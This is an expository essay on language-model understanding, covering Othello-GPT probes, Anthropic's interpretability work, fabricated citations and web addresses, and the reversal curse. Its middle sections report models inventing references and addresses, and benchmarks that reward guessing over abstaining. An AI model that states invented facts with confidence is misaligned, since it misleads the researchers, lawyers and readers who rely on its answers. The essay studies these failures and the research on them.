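An early test of whether prediction can produce a model of anything used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as a single token such as "E3". The model was trained only to predict the next move and never received the rules or a picture of the board.

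On games it had not seen, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, they also altered the activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They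 then let the model finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have been in the model's training data.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) strengthened the result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

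Critics have two good replies. One is that Othello is an unusually convenient example, because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas a newspaper archive doesn't do the same for the state of the world. The other is that a model can give good answers even if its internal map is wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi journeys. It produced usable routes through Manhattan, but the street map they reconstructed from it contained flyovers and connections that don't exist. When they added closures and diversions, it proposed impossible routes. In the same article, the philosopher Ben Levinstein takes the middle position that language models build partial models of how some things work, which operate alongside shallower statistical rules.

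### Unspoken steps in a large model

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence of internal reasoning steps in its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words a model is disposed to produce at each stage of its computation, including words that never appear in its answer. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand sample texts.

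One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed to 6. In tests on 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

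The "spider" pattern might have contained a trace of "8". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the computation, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then used it to find the number.

The method is far from complete. When the researchers made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in several kinds of question, the correct new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

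Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that removing the most active of these patterns reduced multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, but the model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

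These results are hard to reconcile with the 2021 description of a system that stitches word forms together haphazardly, since changing one unspoken concept changes the answer in a way that fits the facts about ants. They also support the critics' warning about fluency, because a model that has lost most of its multi-step reasoning can still write well. A critic can add that the pattern for "spider" connects only to other patterns learned mostly from human writing, so it may be a model of what people write about spiders.

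Evidence from other companies' models is more modest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the version with 14 billion weights usually chose "an" where it was correct. Suppressing its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the later word was influencing the earlier one. When completing rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for planning at the line break in three families of models. All three carried information there that they could have used to plan ahead, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used it at that point.

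## Fabricated citations

Fabricated citations are easier to count than most hallucinations because a cited work either exists or doesn't. References that are almost right are harder to classify. A model may name a real article but get the year or half the title wrong, and a program that looks for close matches may count the reference as fabricated. Published rates therefore depend on how strictly researchers matched references as well as on which models they tested.

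### Tests of what models cite

Researchers still use William Walters and Esther Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) as a baseline. They had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields, then searched by hand for the 636 works it cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Many of the fabricated citations combined a real researcher's name with a title that nobody had published. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantial errors.

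Lawyers cited the invented *Varghese* decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Such filings have continued. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

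Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested whether the prompt affects how many references are real. They gave four models 144 questions in fields from medicine to the humanities, without web access, and collected 17,443 citations. The basic prompt asked for one academic paragraph with five references. Three variants each added a condition: the works had to come from a recent range of years, the text had to survey a field with eight references, or the model must not claim access to memorized documents. A fifth prompt combined all three. A program then searched two scholarly databases for each citation and scored how well the title, authors, year and journal matched. The table gives the percentage of references the program could confirm.

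| Model | Basic | Recent years only | Survey | No claim of memorized documents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The program left between 36% and 61% of the remaining references unresolved, meaning that it found a partial match. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear.

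The condition on dates shows the problem most clearly. The models almost always gave a year in the requested range, which takes no knowledge of the literature, but far fewer of the works existed. A critic would expect this from a system that has learned only the form of a reference. But recent papers also appear less often in training data, so a system with patchy knowledge would make the same errors. Most of these models date from 2024, and all four had to produce references from memory.

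Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases. The share without a close match fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor, GPT-5-mini. It rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's small model, to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a newer model isn't always better at citing.

These percentages are not strictly fabrication rates. Under a looser matching standard, Haiku 4.5's figure dropped to 22.8% and GPT-5-mini's to 9.3%. Naser judged that 58% of the unmatched citations were probably real papers with some details wrong and another 31% were garbled versions of real titles. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Most of the errors looked like poor recall of an actual publication rather than a template filled with plausible words.

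The newest large models do much better. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still do. A closely related error has declined less. When models write code, they sometimes call on software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same rate as GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a comparable study of 2024 models.

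### Invented web addresses

Web search should prevent fabricated citations, since a model can copy the address of a page it has opened. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how often this works in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. For 100 research questions, they collected the addresses cited by eight models with web search and two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. If an address didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted it as stale if the archive held a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as hallucinated may once have worked.

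Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate. It cited an average of 113 addresses per question, so a typical report contained about 15 that had probably never existed.

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. But Google's agent accounts for the whole gap, and it supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't inspect how it works.

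The stale addresses help show where a citation came from. A search index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should cite a few of them. Four OpenAI models cited none, and every dead address they gave was also missing from the archive, which suggests that they made up those addresses even though they had a search engine.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program that tests whether a web address works. GPT-5.1's share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% when it could use the program before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended below 1%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the program too, but it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Such a tool helps only if the model acts on the result, and a working address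 doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim.

### References in published papers

Laboratory tests measure what models produce, but people may catch the mistakes before they publish. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fabricated citations in papers that had already been posted or published. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before journal review), and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed items that weren't academic works, and tried the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

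Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals. The share of references that failed was roughly constant until late 2022, then began to rise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore attributed only the excess over the earlier level to language models, and didn't label any individual reference as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specializes in social science and law.

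From these rates they estimated that papers added to the four archives in 2025 would contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. The data end in August, so the last four months are a projection. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references, which supports the attribution to language models. Many papers had only one or two hallucinated citations among otherwise genuine references, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking every item.

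Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, led a separate audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. Topaz described it in an interview with Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Has AI Caused a Crisis in Biomedical Research?"). Topaz got the idea after asking a chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot added an invented reference, and Topaz checked the references but missed it. A journal editor caught the error. Topaz's team then examined 2.47 million PubMed Central papers and found that fabricated references had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

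The two audits agree that the rise is steep but disagree on its size. A paper in PubMed Central has about 50 references, so an excess of 0.27% amounts to nearly 1,400 references per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times Topaz's figure. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team had to identify each fabricated reference, so it will have missed some. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate also includes references whose titles became harder to find after 2022 for other reasons, so their figure of 146,932 is best read as an indication of scale.

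### Better models and a worse record

Fabricated references can multiply in print even while each new model invents fewer of them. The number that reach publication is the number of references people take from models, multiplied by the share that are fabricated and the share that nobody catches. If better models cut the fabricated share from 20% to 4%, but authors take ten times as many references from chatbots, the number of fabricated references still doubles. (These figures are invented.)

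The published papers also reflect older or weaker models. An author who submitted a paper in early 2025 couldn't have used a model from late 2026, and many people use a small or free model instead of the best one available. Topaz adds that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, and attributes the sharp rise from mid-2024 partly to this delay. Other causes must have contributed, because the rise was also steepest from mid-2024 on the preprint servers, where papers appear much sooner. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI research assistants and chatbots with search had by then made it easy to generate whole reference lists.

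Moderators and journals catch few fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found more untraceable references in papers that arXiv's moderators rejected than in those they accepted, but estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv still got past the moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also compared bioRxiv preprints with the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Once a published paper cites an invented work, the work may appear in Google Scholar, where the next author who looks it up will find it.

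So the published record is poor evidence of current models' ability, because it reflects the combined behavior of authors, editors and software, with a delay. Explaining why the models invent references requires looking at how developers train them.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, derives the errors from the statistics of training. Its main example is birthdays. A model can learn to spell because the same patterns recur in thousands of words, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Citations contain many such arbitrary facts. Even an expert can't deduce an article's exact title, volume or page numbers from other facts about it.

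Their general argument compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods, and use the model as a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with some small corrections,

error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them.

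For birthdays that never appeared in the training data, the model can only guess whether a stated birthday is correct, so it misjudges about half the statements. The formula then implies that nearly all the birthdays it produces for those people will be wrong, which makes sense because a random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The next step in the argument is to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact missing from its training data, using the facts that appear there exactly once. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. Removing one statement at random then has a 20% chance of leaving nothing in the data about that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements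 will also concern someone whose birthday is missing from the training data. This method of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

If the model gives a date for people whose birthdays are missing from its training data, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate on birthdays is therefore at least about 20%, even if it has memorized every birthday in the data, including those it saw only once. The number of birthdays seen once gives an estimate of how many are missing, and the model can still get the ones it saw once right.

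The exact theorem subtracts three corrections from the 20%. The first is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, here 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The second allows for chance in the sample and is about 1.5 points for 100 million statements. The third measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. The floor is roughly 18% before the third correction is subtracted.

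That last correction explains why the model doesn't abstain. If the training text states an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates receives a logarithmic penalty of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among the dates receives a penalty of about 8.2. Abstaining would be more honest, but training pushes the model toward dates because the text contains dates. A pretrained model could avoid the errors only by departing from the statistics of its training text, which would make it worse at the task its developers set it.

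Tests of citations fit this account fairly well. In Naser's comparison, 26.6% of citations were unmatched for research on language and AI, which is plentiful online, and 50.1% for structural engineering research, much of which is behind paywalls. The works that models cited correctly were also unusually famous, and a model can usually reproduce the title of a paper that thousands of others cite without guessing. For the typical model, half of the correctly cited works had more than about 700 citations, compared with the usual 50 to 100 in those fields.

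Kalai and colleagues apply the lower bound on hallucination only to pretrained models. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. So the theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a chatbot. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, which leaves the question of why it so often hasn't.

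### Why grading rewards a guess

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep making things up because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing never has a lower average score than abstaining, however small the chance of being right.

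Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points and 90% gives 9.

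"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten popular tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a scale on which "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with errors. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain, which gives developers who want to top the rankings a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Adding a special test for hallucination won't change this if the better-known tests continue to reward guesses.

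This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Kalai and colleagues show that the scoring rewards guessing, but they don't train two models that differ only in how their answers were graded. Developers also use human raters and other signals that may favor a confident answer for different reasons. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 provide some evidence that post-training matters. The probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterward.

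Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores at least as well as abstaining. This may partly explain why systems with a search engine still produce invented web addresses.

### How a model recognizes a name

Interpretability research studies the activity inside language models, which may show whether a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that appeared when the model processed the name of a film, city, song or athlete it could recall facts about, and other patterns that appeared for names it couldn't. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for unknown names, the chatbot version declined questions about famous people. Strengthening the pattern for known names made it invent facts about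 people who didn't exist.

The researchers had identified these patterns using the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. The model had apparently already learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and post-training then connected this distinction to declining to answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. The model said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

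In one example, they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he had not written. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it said that it couldn't name a paper. The likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The mechanism responds to whether the name is familiar, which is usually but not always a good guide to whether the model can answer. This would also explain why fabricated references so often carry the names of prominent researchers.

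Repeating a question also reveals a model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Naser ran each prompt three times and could match 88.9% of the citations that a model gave at least twice to real publications, but only 28.6% of those it gave once. The model repeats references it has stored, but its invented ones change from one run to the next. Repeated answers therefore help show which references to distrust, whereas a single answer presents real and invented ones with equal confidence.

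### How often the models of late 2026 guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that allows models to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

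A rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 59% and abstained on the rest. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and abstains on 12, so about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong, not 59%. With a rate of 4%, it gives about one wrong answer and abstains on 29. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. The test also covers facts in general, so it doesn't measure how often these models fabricate citations.

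Still, one of the four models guessed about fifteen times as often as another when it lacked the answer, though all four come from leading companies and began with pretraining on text. Greater ability doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon is stronger overall than its predecessor, Argon, but guessed more often, and some earlier reasoning models also hallucinated more than the models they replaced. How often a model guesses seems to depend heavily on choices its developers make after pretraining.

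### Two readings of the guessing

Critics see this research as confirming what they said about text prediction. The pretraining objective rewards text that resembles what people write, which leads to confident falsehoods about facts the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove this mathematically, and in citation tests, models cite nonexistent papers with dates in the requested range and authors who are prominent in the field. On this view, abstention is something developers add afterward to compensate for a basic flaw. The Karpathy example suggests that this fix works poorly, because the model's answer depended on a familiar name when it should have depended on whether the model could recall a paper.

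Opponents can accept the whole derivation and reject the conclusion. The theorem applies to any system that has to match the statistics of its training text, whatever goes on inside it. A learner that perfectly understood birthdays would have the same minimum error rate, because understanding doesn't supply a date it has never come across. Kalai and colleagues explicitly deny that the problem comes from predicting one word after another, which they consider no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. The learner must be allowed to say "I don't know", and the low rates on AA-Omniscience suggest that developers can train a model to do so.

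Opponents of the stochastic parrots view have the better case on fabricated citations, because the best available explanation for them applies equally well to a learner that grasps meaning as well as form. But learning to abstain doesn't prove understanding either. A model could learn to output "I don't know" after unfamiliar names as another pattern from its training, much as it learned to put a year after an author. A stricter test would check whether the model also abstains when asked about people whose names are familiar but whose work it can't recall.

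## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

In the reversal curse, a model has stored a fact but can retrieve it in only one direction, whereas a model that invents a reference usually has no matching fact to recall. The best-known example is GPT-4's difficulty naming Tom Cruise as the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This case is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences about them were in the training data. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts and training models on them in one order only.

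### Three experiments

The researchers used fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a small set of texts. They had GPT-4 make up people such as Daphne Barrington, who directed *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne, who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of these people, every training sentence gave the name before the description, and for another 30, the description always came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact was worded 30 ways in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

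They then asked about the people in new wordings. When the largest GPT-3 model was trained on sentences with the description first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When it was trained on sentences with the name first, it gave the right description 50% of the time, partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly. When the question reversed the training order, the scores fell to 0.1% and 0%.

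A model can answer wrongly and still have partial knowledge, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities. If the training had created even a weak link from the film back to Barrington, her name should have been more likely than a random name from the dataset to follow the description. In 12 comparisons across four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12, the random name was slightly more likely on average. Expanding the dataset to 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did switching to a Llama model or changing the training settings.

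Another experiment used instructions instead of biographies. The models learned 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favorite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". Some models saw instructions that gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and others saw instructions that gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer, to demonstrate how to follow the instruction. On the other 100 pairs, the three Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the question came first in the instructions and below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance, when the answer came first.

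The celebrity test is the most famous of the three but the weakest evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named them 79% of the time, producing 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name a child of each parent, it gave the celebrity's name in only 33% of cases, even though they asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. But GPT-4's post-training may have made it avoid identifying private individuals, and a different prompt might have raised the score. Llama-1 models without post-training also did much better at naming the parent than the child, so caution about privacy can't be the whole explanation.

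Language models can usually infer "B is A" from "A is B" if "A is B" is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size, down to 350 million weights, reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts. The failure occurs when a model has to retrieve in reverse a fact it learned in training. People often omit this distinction and summarize the results as showing that language models can't make the inference at all.

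### Why the reverse prediction need not change

For a training text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the penalty that pretraining tries to reduce is

−[log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + log P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) + …].

Each term in the training objective measures how well the model predicts one token from the tokens before it. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the terms for the film's title reward the model for predicting it after her name. The terms for her name depend only on the text before it, and in these short documents there is little or none. No term measures how well the model predicts "Daphne Barrington" after a mention of the film.

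The simplest possible model is a table with a column for each input and a row for each output. Training on "A is B" raises the score for B in column A. A question that mentions B uses column B, which that training didn't change. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer network. After training only in the forward direction, the block of weights that would hold the reversed facts is still zero, so the correct name scores no higher than any other.

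A real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so training on A could in principle change what the model does with B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning the sentence may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but each adjustment depends only on the prediction the model has just made, not on questions someone might ask later.

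Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, sketched a possible mechanism for this in the paper's LessWrong discussion, titled *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. In his sketch, the model first combines "Tom" and "Cruise", which are separate tokens. A component that responds to the combination then raises the probability of "Mary", followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". The reverse would need a different component that detects the mother's name and raises the probability of "Tom". Nanda called this an "asymmetric look-up table". He was describing his intuition about such networks and had not measured this in GPT-4.

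Bayes' rule does not connect the two directions, because they involve different word orders. The rule converts the probability of B given A into the probability of A given B, but the training sentence has B coming after A, and the reversed question has A coming after B. If a writer always put the name first, an accurate model of that writer would give the reversed order no extra probability. One LessWrong commenter argued that if thousands of people say "A is B" and nobody ever says "B is A", there may be a reason.

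Writers use both orders, though, often in the same document. After training on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, a good predictor of human writing should assign a higher probability to "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". The models in these experiments were trained on examples of this pattern throughout pretraining, and again in the group of facts that appeared in both orders, yet they didn't apply it to new facts. So the reversal curse is a failure even at predicting text.

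### Marcus's reading and the replies

Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that he wished he had thought of the experiment himself. He argued that the training data must contain billions of examples of reversible relationships, so a system that could form abstractions would have learned the general rule and applied it to every new fact. He traced the criticism back through his own 2001 book to a 1988 article by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand *a* in relation to *b* can also understand *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus concluded that neural networks were still "pointillistic masses of blurry memory", whose answers depend on the exact question and on what happened to be in the training set.

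Owain Evans, who led the research, had told Marcus that the models could reverse a fact given in the prompt. Marcus saw this as another weakness. In his view, the model matches a template in one setting and can't apply the abstraction in another.

That understates the models' success in context. The names and descriptions were invented, so the models had never seen those pairs, yet they reversed nearly all of them, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Marcus's argument is stronger for memory. If GPT-3 had stored a relation between Barrington and her film, Berglund and colleagues should have been able to detect some trace of it when starting from the film, but they found none. The stochastic parrots view predicts this kind of memory, which preserves the order of the words but loses the relation.

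Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that "A is B" often doesn't imply "B is A". "The apple is red" can't be reversed, and a model that reversed every such sentence would write nonsense. Berglund and colleagues answered that even a relation that can't be reversed connects two things. Someone who reads that A is the mother of B should be more likely to mention A when B comes up, because mother and child may know, like or resemble each other. But the models' probabilities for the correct name didn't rise.

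Another commenter asked why the flaw matters, since hardly anybody needs to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and if people did ask, the training data would contain the answer in that order. The commenter argued that if the flaw doesn't reduce performance on real tasks, logical symmetry is the wrong standard. The authors partly agreed, and one of them thought the problem's going unnoticed for so long suggested that it had limited practical importance. But they pointed out that a model used for scientific research would need new or neglected facts, which are the least likely to appear in both orders.

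The writer Andrew Mayne doubted the result itself in a post called *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023). In *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication*, he describes training a model on invented books and authors, first in the paper's format and then with the facts moved into the part of each example that the model learns to produce. He reports that the model generalized with the second format. When a similar claim appeared on LessWrong, the researchers replied that they had trained on both parts of each example. They added that the test behind that claim used only one name, Tom Cruise, so the training might have made the model output "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question.

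Later research supports the original finding. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, and other groups reproduced it when they trained models on every word of the documents.

### Training on the missing direction

If the curse arises because training never rewards the reverse prediction, adding such a reward should remove it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) with GLM, a family of models that can learn by ordinary next-token prediction or by filling in blanks. To fill in a blank, the model has to restore a removed stretch of text using the words on both sides.

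Lv and colleagues trained GLM models on Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of invented people, always with the name first, then gave the models the descriptions and asked for the names. The 2-billion-weight and 10-billion-weight versions both scored 0% after next-token training, but 88% and 74% after blank-filling training. The models and the facts were the same, so the difference must come from the training method. They also adapted the blank-filling method to Llama, which was built for next-token prediction, and its score rose by about 70 points.

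Masked diffusion models, a newer type of language model, also learn by restoring hidden tokens, and they suffer less from the curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tries to explain why. But nearly all leading chatbots still generate text from left to right, so other researchers looked for a remedy that keeps next-token prediction.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once normally and once backwards. A sentence that begins with Cruise and ends with his mother's name then also appears with her name first. Reversing the order of all the words turns her name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which doesn't help a model that later has to read or write it normally. So they tried two versions that keep some words in order. One left names intact, and the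 other cut the text into random segments and reversed only the order of the segments.

A Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights went from 0% to 90% at recalling invented people's names from their descriptions when the reversed training text kept names intact, and to 99% when it kept random segments intact. Recalling a description from a name was harder when the original text gave the description first. Keeping names intact raised that score only from 4% to 6%, because the description was still scrambled, while keeping random segments intact raised it to 70%.

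The gains on real people were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them for the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts per question, the standard model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. All these models were small and recalled few facts in either direction. With the same amount of computing, the reverse-trained models could train on only half as much distinct text, and the average score on standard tests dropped from 49.4% to between 47.6% and 48.8%, depending on the method.

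### One fact or two entries

A participant in the LessWrong discussion had predicted that training on reversed text would work but would sidestep the interesting question. Reversing the text amounts to adding "B is A" to the training data, so a model that then answers correctly has not inferred anything. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry investigated whether such remedies give the model one fact it can use in both directions or just store a separate fact for the reverse question.

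Researchers compared ordinary next-token prediction with two methods that train a model to restore hidden words. The first was BERT's standard method, in which the model sees the text on both sides of a blank. The second adapted this to Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, by showing it a copy of the text with blanks and training it to write out the complete text. On reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, BERT scored 86% and Gemma 45% with these methods, while next-token prediction stayed near zero.

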